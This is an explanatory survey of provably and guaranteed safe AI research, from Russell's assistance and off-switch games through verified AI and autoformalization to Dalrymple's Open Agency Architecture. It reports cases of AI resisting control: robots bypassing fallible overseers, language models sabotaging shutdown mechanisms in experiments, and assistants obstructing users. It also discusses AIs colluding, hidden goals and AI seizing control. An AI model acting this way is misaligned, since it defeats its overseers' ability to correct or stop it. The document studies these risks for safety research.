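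In his 2019 slides, Russell explained how such an uncertain robot could still be useful. A request for coffee shows that coffee is worth more than the robot had assumed, and the robot's uncertainty about everything else doesn't matter if it leaves everything else unchanged. Leaving things unchanged is usually a good idea, because the world already reflects the choices of people acting on their preferences. This answer works well for coffee but is less convincing for a task like reorganising a country's power supply, where leaving everything else unchanged is impossible.

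### When behaviour does not reveal preferences

Someone who loses a game of chess has usually made a mistake, but a robot that assumes she plays perfectly will conclude that she wanted to lose. Watching more games won't necessarily help, because the same moves could come from a bad player trying to win or a brilliant one trying to lose. To tell them apart, the robot needs some independent knowledge of how people think and make mistakes.

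Russell agrees, and says that machines will need much better models of human cognition. Malik and colleagues showed that an assistance game doesn't have to assume the person is rational. That removes a mathematical obstacle, but someone still has to supply an accurate model of the person's mistakes. Books, films and court records might help, because they show both how people behave and what others think of their behaviour.

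People's preferences also change, and it might be easier for a machine to change them than to satisfy them. In 2017 Russell proposed requiring the machine to maximise the person's original preferences, so that it would gain nothing by altering them. By 2022 he considered the problem open. Newborns don't have the preferences of adults, so a machine can't treat every change as illegitimate. He asked whether it should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two.

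People also come into conflict, and some want to hurt others. In his 2019 slides, Russell suggests giving no weight to preferences such as sadism and envy. That may well be right, but it is a moral judgement that designers can't make from observed behaviour alone.

### Assistance games in 2025

For years, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, typically with ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell and colleagues solved one with more than 10^400 possible goals. In their game, set in a version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The assistant has to infer the plan from her actions and help her build the house.

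A standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict both the goal and the person's next actions, then uses those predictions to plan ahead. Laidlaw and colleagues first tested it with a simulated person, who needed 245 building actions on average when working alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about a quarter of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced the number only to 241.

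Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When someone removed a block or two from a wall that was too high, it removed the other extra blocks.

These results show that assistance games can work on a much larger scale, but they measure helpfulness and do not prove that the assistant is safe. The network only approximates a solution, and its performance depends on an accurate model of the user. Laidlaw and colleagues based their user model on 18 recorded sessions with five people. They also warned that a shortcut they had tried with the standard algorithm, rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, could give it a reason to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

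*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) put the game into a more standard form, with chance determining the action's value. In December 2025, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon objected in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that this version portrayed an irrational person as someone who tries to minimise her own payoff, and that the robot didn't learn her preferences. In their version, the person communicates with the robot by choosing between options, and the robot uses her choices to estimate what she values.

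They confirmed that the robot always defers to a fully rational person. If the person is less than fully rational, the robot will remain under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her preferences, rather than producing a single best estimate as a standard neural network does. Even then, deference is not guaranteed. In the earlier example, the robot was uncertain but still bypassed anyone who erred more than a third of the time.

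Benavoli and colleagues also criticised a common way of training language models, in which people must say which of two answers is better. Sometimes a person can't compare the answers, perhaps because one is kinder and the other more accurate. If she has to choose anyway, she may choose differently on another day. The robot will then treat her judgement as unreliable and have less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to say that two options are incomparable.

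Benavoli and colleagues' last proposal is to give the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that the robot considers the value of its task only when choosing among options that obey the instruction. They cite experiments in which language models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. A penalty for evading shutdown might not prevent this. If the penalty were 100 points, a robot that maximises its total score would still evade shutdown for a task worth 101. The priority rule works much like Weld and Etzioni's constraints, since no task is valuable enough to justify breaking it.

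## Verified AI, trustworthy AI and autoformalization

Russell's theorems describe an idealised robot that always makes the best choice given its beliefs. Other computer scientists asked how to verify the AI that engineers were already putting into cars and hiring software. Sanjit Seshia at Berkeley and Jeannette Wing at Columbia both came from formal methods, the branch of computer science that deals with specifications and proofs. Christian Szegedy, then at Google, wanted machines to learn to reason by reading mathematics. Dalrymple and colleagues list all three programmes among the central examples of guaranteed safe AI, although none was mainly about controlling superintelligent machines.

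### Verified AI

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry first wrote *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as a white paper for a workshop on AI safety. They revised it the following year, and a journal version appeared in 2022. Their goal was AI with "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness" relative to mathematical requirements.

Their verifier takes three inputs: a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E) and a property (Φ). It checks whether S, running together with E, satisfies Φ. It outputs "yes", sometimes with a proof, or "no", usually with a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the property and gives engineers something to fix. In the 2024 paper's terms, E is most of the world model and Φ is the safety specification.

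A chip designer can usually write down all three inputs. For an AI system, each of them is hard to write, and Seshia and colleagues identified five challenges, with a remedy for each:

1. Nobody can list everything that matters in rush-hour traffic. The system should identify the assumptions its safety depends on, check them as it runs, and gather data to improve the model of its environment.
2. Some tasks, such as recognising a pedestrian, may have no formal definition. Engineers should specify the behaviour of the whole system instead.
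3. A neural network is too complicated to analyse part by part, and it may change as it learns. Researchers should find simpler mathematical descriptions of it, and have it explain its predictions.
4. Most verification tools only answer yes or no. Researchers should build tools that measure how well a system meets a requirement, and that generate realistic random data for training and testing.
5. Nobody had a general method for building learning systems that are correct from the start. Engineers should use the specification during training, and combine proofs made at design time with checks made while the system runs.

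### Specifying the whole car

A self-driving car shows why it helps to specify the whole system. Its pedestrian detector, a neural network, reports whether an image contains a person. To state formally that the detector is always right, an engineer would have to define which arrays of pixels show a person, including people in wheelchairs, in costume or half hidden by a hedge. "No collision" is much easier to formalise, because it only means that the car stays some minimum distance from every other object, and an engineer can define that without referring to the network.

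It also helps to determine how good the detector has to be. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, takes half a second to react and then slows by 8 m/s every second. It covers 10 m before it starts to brake and 25 m while braking, so it has to detect someone standing in the road from at least 35 m away. Failing to detect her at 60 m does no harm, but if the car first detects her at 20 m, it will hit her at more than 15 m/s.

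But the proof still has to show that the detector finds real people within 35 m, which depends on what they look like to a camera in rain or glare. Either the world model describes this or the proof assumes it, so the difficulty remains, though it is no longer in the specification.

Seshia and colleagues thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to build a self-driving car that was correct by construction. They suggested backing up the design with Simplex, an approach that pairs a complex, error-prone controller with a simpler, formally verified one. The 2024 paper's call for a trustworthy backup follows the same reasoning.

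### Uncertain surroundings

Verification engineers traditionally assume the environment can do anything within stated limits, as in the aircraft proof. On a road, this assumption produces too many false alarms. If an oncoming car could swerve at any moment, no car on a two-lane road counts as safe, and the verifier will report many collisions that almost never happen in practice.

One alternative is to estimate probabilities from data. Seshia's group had built models of human drivers from recordings of volunteers in driving simulators. Such estimates are uncertain, and Seshia and colleagues wanted the model to represent that uncertainty. Suppose the data show only that an oncoming driver crosses the centre line between 1 and 3 times in every 100 million encounters. A cautious verifier uses the higher figure, so the chance of meeting such a driver over a million encounters is at most 3%. Such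 a model combines probability with Knightian uncertainty about what the probability is, and Dalrymple and colleagues later asked for world models that handle both.

The car can also monitor its assumptions. If its safety depends on oncoming traffic staying below 30 m/s, it can measure the speeds and slow down when a vehicle exceeds the limit. Ideally the car would assume no more than it needs to, but it may have to rely on a stronger assumption that its sensors can check, and it will then lose its guarantee more often than necessary. Seshia and colleagues had extracted such checkable assumptions only in simple cases.

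Even with good models, the verifier may not reach an answer. Cars combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, and whether such a system can reach a given state is undecidable in general, even when its equations of motion are quite simple. Seshia and colleagues were therefore willing to use methods that are incomplete or even unsound. One of these, falsification, treats verification as an optimisation problem. A program simulates the car and measures how close it comes to hitting something. It then varies the scenario, for instance by changing the pedestrian's speed, to minimise that distance. If the distance reaches zero, the program has found a counterexample, which engineers can also use to retrain the network.

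However, a collision may still be possible even if the search finds none. Seshia and colleagues counted such searches as formal verification because they start from a formal specification, but finding no collision wouldn't provide the guarantee the 2024 definition requires. Their programme also concentrated on machines for which engineers can define safety in terms of distances and speeds. It didn't provide a general specification of harm, which an AI with wider powers would need.

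### Wing's trustworthy AI

In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2021) wanted to extend two decades of research on trustworthy computing to AI. She had spent 2002 and 2003 at Microsoft, where a project using formal methods found bugs in device drivers, which caused many of Windows's "blue screens of death". Researchers had come to expect trustworthy computers to be reliable, safe, secure, private, available and usable. For AI, she added accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability and ethics.

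She didn't think that people could prove all of these. Her main candidates for proof were safety, robustness, privacy and fairness, while transparency and ethics might never have a formal definition. Even for the candidates, people have to choose what to prove. A hiring program that selects exactly the qualified applicants makes no mistakes about any group, but if half of one group and 30% of another are qualified, it will select the two groups at different rates. It satisfies one common definition of fairness and violates another, and verification can't establish which is right. The right definition of robustness also depends on the task. A program that spots cars on the road should ignore a dent in a door, but one that inspects cars in a factory should detect it.

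Wing starts from the usual statement in formal methods, M ⊨ P, which means that the model M satisfies the property P. Engineers often add the environment and write E, M ⊨ P. For a self-driving car, M is the car and E is the traffic, roads and pedestrians. To verify the neural network itself, she proposed a third version:

D, M ⊨ P

Here M is the trained network and D is the data, including what its developers have now and what it will be given later. The property can involve probabilities. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much including one person's record can change the probability of any result. Under a common version with the parameter set at 0.1, a result with a 20% probability without the record can have at most about a 22% probability with it.

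Ordinary proofs cover every input, which is too strong a requirement for a network that sometimes makes mistakes. Covering every possible distribution of inputs is no easier, because a network that gets even one picture wrong is wrong every time under a distribution that contains only that picture. Wing therefore wanted proofs to cover a limited class of distributions, which D would describe.

For instance, suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the pictures from one distribution. Let D include every distribution that changes the probability of any set of pictures by at most two percentage points. The error rate is then at most 3% under every distribution in D. If the network is moved to a city where the streets look very different, the theorem no longer applies.

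Someone also has to justify D, the description of the data. Wing recognised that this justification might be circular, because the assumptions about future data could be the same ones that the developers made when they built the network. She suggested testing those assumptions with separate statistical methods, or starting with a description small enough for people to inspect and then refining it.

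By 2021 researchers could already prove some properties of neural networks. Wing cited tools that use interval analysis, which feeds ranges through a network instead of single numbers. For example, if a unit computes 2x − y and replaces any negative result with zero, then for x between 1 and 1.1 and y between 0.5 and 0.7, the output lies between 1.3 and 1.7. This takes only a few calculations, although the ranges contain infinitely many inputs. The computed ranges can become too wide, though. If a network subtracts x from itself and x lies between 0 and 1, simple interval analysis gives a range from −1 to 1, even though the result is always 0. Wing noted that each existing tool dealt with only one property and that the tools were still hard to use on industrial-size systems.

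Wing's formula added an explicit place for assumptions about data and for guarantees that hold only with some probability. But D, M ⊨ P covers only a network's inputs and outputs, not their effects on the world. Her version with E can cover those effects, but she left open, among other questions, how to extend a proof about a network to the whole car.

### Szegedy's autoformalization

Someone also has to produce the formal statements and the proofs. Szegedy (2020), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, proposed an AI that learns to read ordinary mathematics and translate it into a form a computer can check. Szegedy's 2019 draft of the same title describes the design in detail. People had spent more than 20 person-years formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. At that rate, most of mathematics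 would remain informal for decades.

He thought that an AI should learn to translate and to prove at the same time. A program can master Go by playing against itself, but mathematics has no opponent to suggest what to try next, and nobody has a formula for which theorems are interesting. Human papers and textbooks supply a huge stock of interesting problems. The simplest version of the system would work in a loop:

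1. A translation model turns an informal statement into several formal candidates.
2. A prover tries to prove or refute each candidate.
3. The system keeps a candidate if the proof checker accepts a proof of it and the statement isn't trivial.
4. The translation model trains on the new pairs of informal and formal statements, and the prover trains on the new proofs.

A better prover can help the translator by filling larger gaps in informal arguments, and a better translator gives the prover more to work on.

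But a true statement can still be a bad translation. For example, a translator might turn "every whole number above 1 has a prime factor" into "every whole number above 1 has a factor". This is true, since 1 is a factor of everything, so the checker will accept a proof. If the system then trains on this pair, it learns to leave out "prime" again. Szegedy worried that such errors could compound and make the translations steadily worse.

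He suggested rejecting statements that the prover can establish without the results the original text relies on. The system could also translate a candidate back into ordinary language and compare it with the source. He considered this filtering one of the weakest parts of his proposal. The loop could also fail in other ways: the first translator might not be good enough to get it started, the system might fill up with statements it can never prove, or it might master one area of mathematics and fail to move to the next.

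Szegedy called this loop naïve and thought it unlikely to work, because mathematical prose depends so much on context. A paper may rely on definitions in a textbook, or use one term in two slightly different senses. In his preferred design, the translator only has to be roughly right. From an image of the page, it predicts an embedding, a list of numbers that places statements with similar meanings close together. A second network starts from theorems that the system has already proved and applies rules of inference to move towards the predicted embedding. Each step is valid, so every statement it reaches is true. If it reaches a non-trivial statement close enough to the target, the system treats that statement as the translation and retrains on it. If it misses, it can still learn by treating the statement it reached as the target.

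Automated proving already worked fairly well. Szegedy's conference slides, *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI* (2020), report that his group's system proved 50% of a set of theorems after learning to imitate human proofs, and that a version that learned without human proofs proved 56%.

Direct translation proved more promising than Szegedy had expected. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), which he co-wrote with Wu, Jiang and others, reported that language models could translate 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026) describe "amazing progress" in 2025, but the first challenge they list is still whether the formal version is the same as the original.

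For guaranteed safe AI, autoformalization could provide proofs for the verifier and help people turn their requirements into specifications. Szegedy imagined a system that would take a request in plain language and return a specification, a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A person would still have to check that the specification matched the request.

His programme also has no world model. A translator could formalise an engineer's description of how aircraft move, but it couldn't check whether the description was accurate. This mattered less for Szegedy's original aims of automating mathematics and programming and reaching general intelligence. He later presented autoformalization as a route to AI safety as well, according to TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*.

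## The Open Agency Architecture, 2022 and 2023

Szegedy's translator could put a description of the world into formal language, but someone had to supply the description. On 20 December 2022, David "davidad" Dalrymple proposed in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* that people and AI systems write this description, or world model, together on a scale nobody had attempted. An AI would use the world model to make plans, and a verifier would check each plan before anyone carried it out.

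In an earlier post, *AI Neorealism*, Dalrymple had said he wanted an AI that "helps us ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks worse than the existing ones. The acute risk period is the time when AI could cause a disaster that humanity never recovers from. For example, a small group might use AI to seize permanent control of the world, or an AI might seize it for itself. AI systems might also acquire nearly all the means of production through a long series of individually harmless transactions.

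Dalrymple would have preferred an AI that people could trust as a virtuous moral agent, but he doubted that anyone would work out how to build one in time, so he intended his architecture as a stopgap. It had to be powerful enough to protect people from more dangerous AI, yet limited enough for a verifier to check. He also didn't want to rely on training happening to produce a well-behaved network, because a much larger network might differ abruptly from the ones researchers had studied.

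### Modelling, planning and acting

The architecture divides the work of a single AI agent into three stages:

1. People and AI systems build a world model from scientific data and establish what the people want.
2. An AI plans against the model and those preferences.
3. Other AI systems carry out the plan in real time.

Dalrymple compared this with MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and Atari games by learning a model of each game and using it to look ahead. He thought MuZero could probably still beat GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, at Go, so separating the model from the planning need not make an AI weak. But MuZero's model consists of numbers that people can't interpret. Dalrymple wanted a model that people fully understood, which he acknowledged was more speculative.

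### What came from Eric Drexler

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie, credits Eric Drexler of Oxford with the name "open agency" and many of the high-level ideas. Dalrymple proofread the explanation. LessWrong, the forum where Dalrymple published his proposal, names both men on its *Open Agency Architecture* page. But Drexler didn't publish his version, *The Open Agency Model*, until 22 February 2023, two months after Dalrymple's.

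The ideas were older than the post. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) had already criticised treating a superintelligent system as the mind of a single rational agent. In replies under his own proposal, Dalrymple called Drexler's arguments about collusion between AIs convincing, and Drexler joined the discussion there. One of them probably got the name from the other before Drexler's post appeared.

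An open agency works like an organisation. People give a goal to several generative models, which propose different plans. Other models criticise the plans and help people choose one, and further systems carry it out in small steps, with budgets and deadlines. Drexler thought this suited jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, while a single agent was fine for driving a car. Even a very capable model could fill any of the roles. He argued that separating the roles would make imperfectly aligned systems less dangerous.

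Dalrymple's architecture has the same division of roles and limited tasks as Drexler's. Drexler's post contains no formal world model or proofs, so those parts appear to be Dalrymple's.

One of Drexler's readers objected that choosing one plan out of four billion conveys only 32 bits of information about what people want, while a plan for an advanced task contains thousands of bits. Most of the plan's details would therefore reflect the model that wrote it. A formal specification bears on this objection because it can constrain all four billion plans at once, although only in the respects it covers.

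### Managing a reservoir

Dalrymple had planetary problems in mind, but a small invented example can show what each part of his design does. A reservoir that can hold 100 million cubic metres of water contains 80 million, and a storm is due next week. The operators can release some water beforehand. Farmers want to keep it for the summer, and people in a town below the dam want to avoid a flood.

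Representatives of the farmers and the town start with an agenda-setting system, which helps them agree on what to negotiate. They might decide to discuss how much water to release and leave a second dam for another year.

AI services called modellers then do the laborious work of describing the reservoir, the river and the storm in a formal language, and hydrologists review it much as programmers review each other's code. Some modellers look for events that the model permits but people would find very surprising. If the model lets the reservoir fill without any rain, for instance, it may contain a mistake, or the hydrologists may have forgotten a spring. A version-control system records every edit, who has approved it and where the reviewers disagree. When two hydrologists can't agree about the storm, the system keeps both of their models.

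Elicitors are AI services that help people express their wishes in the same formal language. The town asks for an overflow probability of at most 2%. Some elicitors look for outcomes that satisfy every stated wish but people would hate. Emptying the reservoir would prevent an overflow, so the farmers add a minimum water level. Preferences depend on the model, so they need their own version control. For example, if the modellers divide the river into three stretches, someone has to turn a limit on "the river's level" into a limit for each stretch.

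A reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error, now trains on the model instead of the real dam. It looks for policies, or rules for choosing actions, that do well under different weightings of the wishes. Meanwhile, a verified simulator searches for ways the current policy could go wrong, and the learning system trains on those cases too.

The simulator uses branch and bound, a method that divides the possibilities into groups, calculates how bad the worst case in each group could be, and subdivides only the groups that might contain a failure. If the operators release 20 million cubic metres, the reservoir has room for another 40 million, so the simulator can rule out failure for all storms that add less than that in one step. Another AI can suggest which group to examine next, and a bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false result.

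Next, a bargaining solver calculates how much each party values each policy. Suppose three policies satisfy the requirements:

| Water released (million cubic metres) | Value to farmers | Value to town |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 2 |
| 30 | 6 | 5 |
| 40 | 2 | 7 |

All three are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy on the list is better for one party without being worse for the other. Dalrymple wrote code to choose among such policies for two parties, and Turan, Collins and colleagues describe it in a May 2023 roadmap that he co-wrote. The code starts from what each party could expect if a coin toss decided which of them chose the policy. The farmers would release 20 million and the town 40 million, so the coin toss is worth 5.5 on average to the farmers and 4.5 to the town. The code then maximises the product of the two parties' gains over those values, a rule known as Nash bargaining.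 Here it selects 30 million, the only policy in the table that both parties prefer to the coin toss.

The parties read a report that compares this policy with what would happen without it, and vote on whether to deploy it. If they approve, a top-level policy plans the week's releases. It delegates tasks such as opening a gate to narrower policies that run for a very short time. A large group of estimators combines the readings from the gauges, so a single faulty gauge has little influence. Kolly and Segerie add that if something malfunctions, people can delete the top-level policy and go back to the earlier stages.

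### Plans that pass under every model

The two hydrologists' models give different probabilities that the dam will overflow:

| Water released (million cubic metres) | First model | Second model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 3% | 1.75% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Dalrymple's design requires the plan to meet the town's 2% limit under both models, so releasing 10 million fails and releasing 20 million passes. Releasing 10 million would meet the limit if the operators considered the models equally likely, but they may have no good reason to do so.

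A plan that passes under both models also passes under every weighted average of them. Whatever weights the operators choose, releasing 20 million carries a risk between 0.1% and 1.5%. A set of probability distributions that includes all such averages is convex, and mathematicians call it a credal set if it is also closed. With a credal set, the operators can use probabilities for the storm without assigning any to the models themselves, so which model is right remains a matter of Knightian uncertainty. Dalrymple called his world model "infra-Bayesian", after a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, but he mostly meant credal sets, which others had already studied under several names.

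The set has to include a model close to reality, but each added model can rule out more plans. Suppose a third hydrologist thinks there is a 5% chance of more water than the whole reservoir can hold. No release will then satisfy the 2% limit. One of Dalrymple's readers described the hope that, for any harmful plan, some model in the set will reveal the harm, while a few useful plans will pass under every model. The reader thought that much of the difficulty lay in this step, and that if it worked, someone should be able to demonstrate it with a tiny example. Dalrymple apparently agreed and had such a demonstration on his list.

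Kolly and Segerie knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation, not even a small one. They also reported Kosoy's claim that only three people fully understood her theory, which would be a problem for a project that needs experts from every field to check the model line by line.

### Scientific Sufficiency

Dalrymple thought his plan would work if four assumptions were true, and he considered all four quite plausible. He expected that if one was false, people would discover this before deployment, which would make the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

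The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that AI can help produce a world model that is accurate enough to end the acute risk period and that people understand as well as they understand existing science. Kolly and Segerie imagined the model as a combination of Google Earth and the video games Grand Theft Auto IV and Kerbal Space Program. The model would probably need a large part of human knowledge, much of it not yet in a form a computer can use. Dalrymple agreed that building it would be one of the most significant scientific projects in history, but he believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

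Kolly and Segerie thought the model could leave out physics below the level of quantum chemistry, because the verifier would reject any plan that might interfere with a particle accelerator. A model of a room would include molecules only if someone was doing chemistry there. But they didn't know how much of the biosphere and human society the model would have to include.

A later reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post found the comparison with the collider very implausible, especially given the computing power required. The comparison does seem optimistic, because the collider's designers could rely on well-tested equations for magnets and particle beams, and nobody has equally good equations for an economy or an election. Dalrymple would presumably respond by leaving human behaviour uncertain, though that would make it harder for a useful plan to pass.

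Dalrymple argued that it was still easier to build a model people understand than to extract what a large trained network knows. People could discard whatever they didn't understand. He thought this would work for models but not for policies. In Go, for example, anyone can learn the rules in a few minutes, but nobody fully understands how the best programs play. He therefore wanted people to read the model, and a verifier to check the policy.

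### Deontic Sufficiency

The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is that people can list understandable features of the future that would make humanity's survival very likely. "Deontic" means concerned with what is permitted or required. Each feature has a value of zero or less. For the reservoir, one feature might be zero while the river stays below the flood wall and −2 if it rises two metres above it. Dalrymple assumed that an existential catastrophe would be unlikely if all the features were close to zero, and that some achievable plan would keep them there.

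This requires much less than a complete account of human values. In an example that Kolly and Segerie attribute to him, people can protect their hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, even if they know nothing about music. He hoped to define most of the features in terms of boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings. A plan would violate a boundary if it interfered with what was inside. This definition could cover violence and pandemics but probably not cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

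Some readers wondered why anyone should write a formal specification, since people don't know exactly what they want and are bad at evaluating even a few hundred lines of formal text. They suggested that an AI could consult people's informal judgement directly. Dalrymple replied that informal judgement is inconsistent, and that societies have reduced serious harm by writing increasingly precise laws. He also pointed out that at least three people had reviewed each of the billions of lines of code at Google. But Google can fix a mistake after users complain, and that might not be possible with a specification for preventing extinction.

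Readers also asked whether this was basically Russell's provably beneficial AI. Dalrymple saw a lot of similarity. He had once criticised Russell, arguing that no formal model can prove anything about the real world, but had come to think good enough models were possible. His proposal differed from Russell's in using credal sets, and in asking people to state their preferences in conversation instead of having a machine infer them from behaviour. He didn't think a stopgap needed much information about human values.

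In August 2023 Dalrymple posted on LessWrong a list of core AI safety problems and his hoped-for solutions. One problem was that the easiest plan might take control of far more than necessary. He suggested penalising a plan for making the world diverge from the course it would take if no powerful AI acted. An AI might then try to control people so that they behaved exactly as predicted. To avoid this, the world model would treat human decisions as deeply uncertain, so that the best way to limit the divergence would be to leave people alone.

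One reader didn't see how this could work, because every useful action has countless small effects on the future. The reader also asked how a specification could rule out an AI that persuades people of falsehoods, when good reasoning is so hard to define. Dalrymple answered that the planning AI would argue only that its policy met the specification in the model, and would have no opportunity to argue about what people should want. He conceded that someone could deliberately misuse the system by adding a detailed model of how people respond to language.

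### Model-Checking Feasibility

A verifier must also be able to prove useful things about what a trained policy will do. Dalrymple's Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis is that this will become possible soon enough to matter, with AI speeding up the search for a proof without affecting its correctness.

Kolly and Segerie were encouraged by recent progress. In 2017 the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons, and by 2022 branch and bound could handle a million. Many of these proofs concerned narrow questions, such as whether a slight change to a picture could change the label a network gives it, but Dalrymple needed proofs about how a policy would affect the world over a long period. Researchers had applied model checking to reinforcement-learning agents only in simple environments, and Kolly and Segerie were unsure whether the methods would scale within a few years.

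The later reviewer who doubted the collider comparison thought that a useful AI would have to be able to build and run a robot factory, but that proving the factory safe seemed quite implausible. The reviewer was also unsure whether the approach could handle household robots, or software that AI writes for people to run on their own computers.

A successful proof would still be valuable. Researchers worry that training might give a network hidden goals, so that it behaves well until its circumstances change. Dalrymple pointed out that model checking would rule out the bad behaviour whatever its cause, at least in circumstances the world model includes.

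The AIs might also collude with each other. Dalrymple agreed with Drexler that designers could make this very unlikely, but he thought it would take care and a large number of systems. He expected that only two AIs, as in a debate, would almost certainly collude once they were intelligent enough. He was less worried about the AIs that guide the verifier's search, since choosing which possibilities to examine first gives them little opportunity to coordinate or gain power.

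Nate Soares of MIRI had a more basic objection to dividing AI into separate services. In a passage in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, he predicted that either the services would be too weak to matter or one of them would be intelligent enough to bring back the whole alignment problem. Dalrymple replied that in his design the intelligent service would be the planner, and that the specification and the verifier would keep it directed at the right objective. He accepted that he was avoiding the central problem if that problem was how to build an AI that humanity could defer to forever.

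A commenter answered that the central problem was narrower, namely how an AI could gain knowledge that people lack without killing them, and that the problem would already arise while the AI was building the world model. Dalrymple expected the modellers mainly to organise existing science, leaving the superhuman engineering to the planner. But Kolly and Segerie describe the modellers as language models close to human-level general intelligence. People would therefore need to use very capable AI safely before the verifier had a complete world model.

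### Time-Bounded Optimization

The fourth assumption, the Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis, is that developers can train effective agents that work for a limited period and don't make their influence permanent. Dalrymple was "pretty confident" of this one.

Kolly and Segerie describe a reward that turns negative if the agent doesn't stop on time. For example, a gate controller might earn one point a minute for the first hour and lose ten points for every minute after that. It would score 60 if it stopped on time and 50 if it ran a minute late, so it would have a reason to stop. This works like a timer and doesn't give anyone a way to switch the controller off early.

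However, a controller with a deadline on Friday has no incentive to leave any water for Saturday, so the specification must also cover the state of the world when the agent stops. Rewarding the agent for stopping during training also doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will stop, so the verifier would still have to prove that it will.

It is also unclear how long the top-level policy should run. Dalrymple suggested that the coalition in charge might choose a limit of several decades, to allow time to solve the full alignment problem. Kolly and Segerie mentioned a limit of a week, with perhaps a minute for the narrower policies. They reported that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding requirements that would keep people safe for a few weeks, but warned that relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky.

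Dalrymple's claim that a failed assumption would lead only to a flop is most convincing for model checking, because nobody deploys the policy if the verifier can't find a proof. But if the world model or the specification omits something, the proof may succeed anyway, with no warning of the omission. The AIs that look for surprising or unwelcome outcomes would find some omissions, but they can't find an event that the model doesn't represent.

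### Cost and politics

Kolly and Segerie admired the plan, though they called it "crazy". They expected it to be slow and expensive. The major AI companies would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year, and probably longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing power. The plan also had many parts, all of which had to work.

The timing was especially difficult because the project needed AI close to human-level general intelligence to write the world model, so it couldn't finish until shortly before someone might build a dangerous system. Kolly and Segerie thought the necessary AI would be more than capable of publishing original research at a leading machine-learning conference, which they considered roughly the level at which AI could start to improve itself. They thought OpenAI's plan at the time, to have AI help with alignment research, might be more realistic because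 it required less capable systems. But they thought Dalrymple's plan had the advantage of not setting off a destructive race if it failed.

They also disliked leaving so much to a political bargain. Someone would have to decide whether countries, religions, companies and future generations should all take part, and how much weight each should have. The bargaining solver can't be used to decide this, because it needs the parties and their weights as inputs. In the reservoir example, adding a fishing village would change the result.

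Dalrymple wrote much of the annex to Kolly and Segerie's post, where he presented the bargaining as an advantage. He argued that governments and companies would be more willing to join a coalition if they knew how it would use the resulting AI and expected to do better than in a race. Different companies could contribute different parts, as they had in the Apollo programme. He accepted that the plan would have to specify who received bargaining power, and suggested citizens' assemblies or elected representatives. His argument depends on leaders believing that even the winner of a race might face a catastrophe, and he thought many of them already believed this.

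The annex also set out a timetable. Researchers would run early experiments in the third quarter of 2023, and companies would start their first projects by the end of the year. AI companies would formally commit to investing more in the architecture in late 2024 or 2025, and an international consortium would be building it by 2029. To get these commitments, Dalrymple wanted a public position paper signed by famous researchers.

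One of the two co-authors, Kolly and Segerie, later judged in a review that Dalrymple had done much better than expected at building a coalition but had largely skipped the experiments, including an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", a toy version of the system inside a video game. The reviewer's main concern was that nobody had built it in two years, because an easy project should have been finished by then and people needed to know if it was hard. Another commenter, who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year, had no idea what the phrase could mean.

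### Smaller versions

The May 2023 roadmap by Turan and colleagues listed nine projects and proposed starting with ordinary institutional decisions, such as how to divide a public budget. In the simplest version, the world model is a group of experts who write down the outcomes they expect from each option. The options are all the ways to divide the budget among the proposals without exceeding it. Participants name what they care about, and the system suggests a way to measure it, such as a standard index of inequality for fairness. They then use sliders to adjust the weight of each measure and watch the ranking of the options change.

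One of the projects would train a language model to write formal world models. The language model would first describe existing formal models in plain English, then learn to reconstruct each one from its description. This resembles Szegedy's loop and has the same risk that a translation will be valid but wrong.

Such a prototype could show whether the negotiation works and whether people find the tools useful. It would tell us little about whether a verifier can control a powerful AI, because Turan and colleagues left most of the work on model checking and time limits to other projects.

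*Gaia Network*, a December 2023 proposal, gives up more of the formality. It criticises Dalrymple's design for separating the building of the world model too far from the actions based on it, and for not explaining who would run the narrow policies or whether they implied a planned economy. It suggests a network of many small agents, each with its own model of one part of the world, such as a single farm. Each agent makes predictions, recommends or takes actions, and corrects its model based on the results. Agents can choose between competing models, much as people choose between websites.

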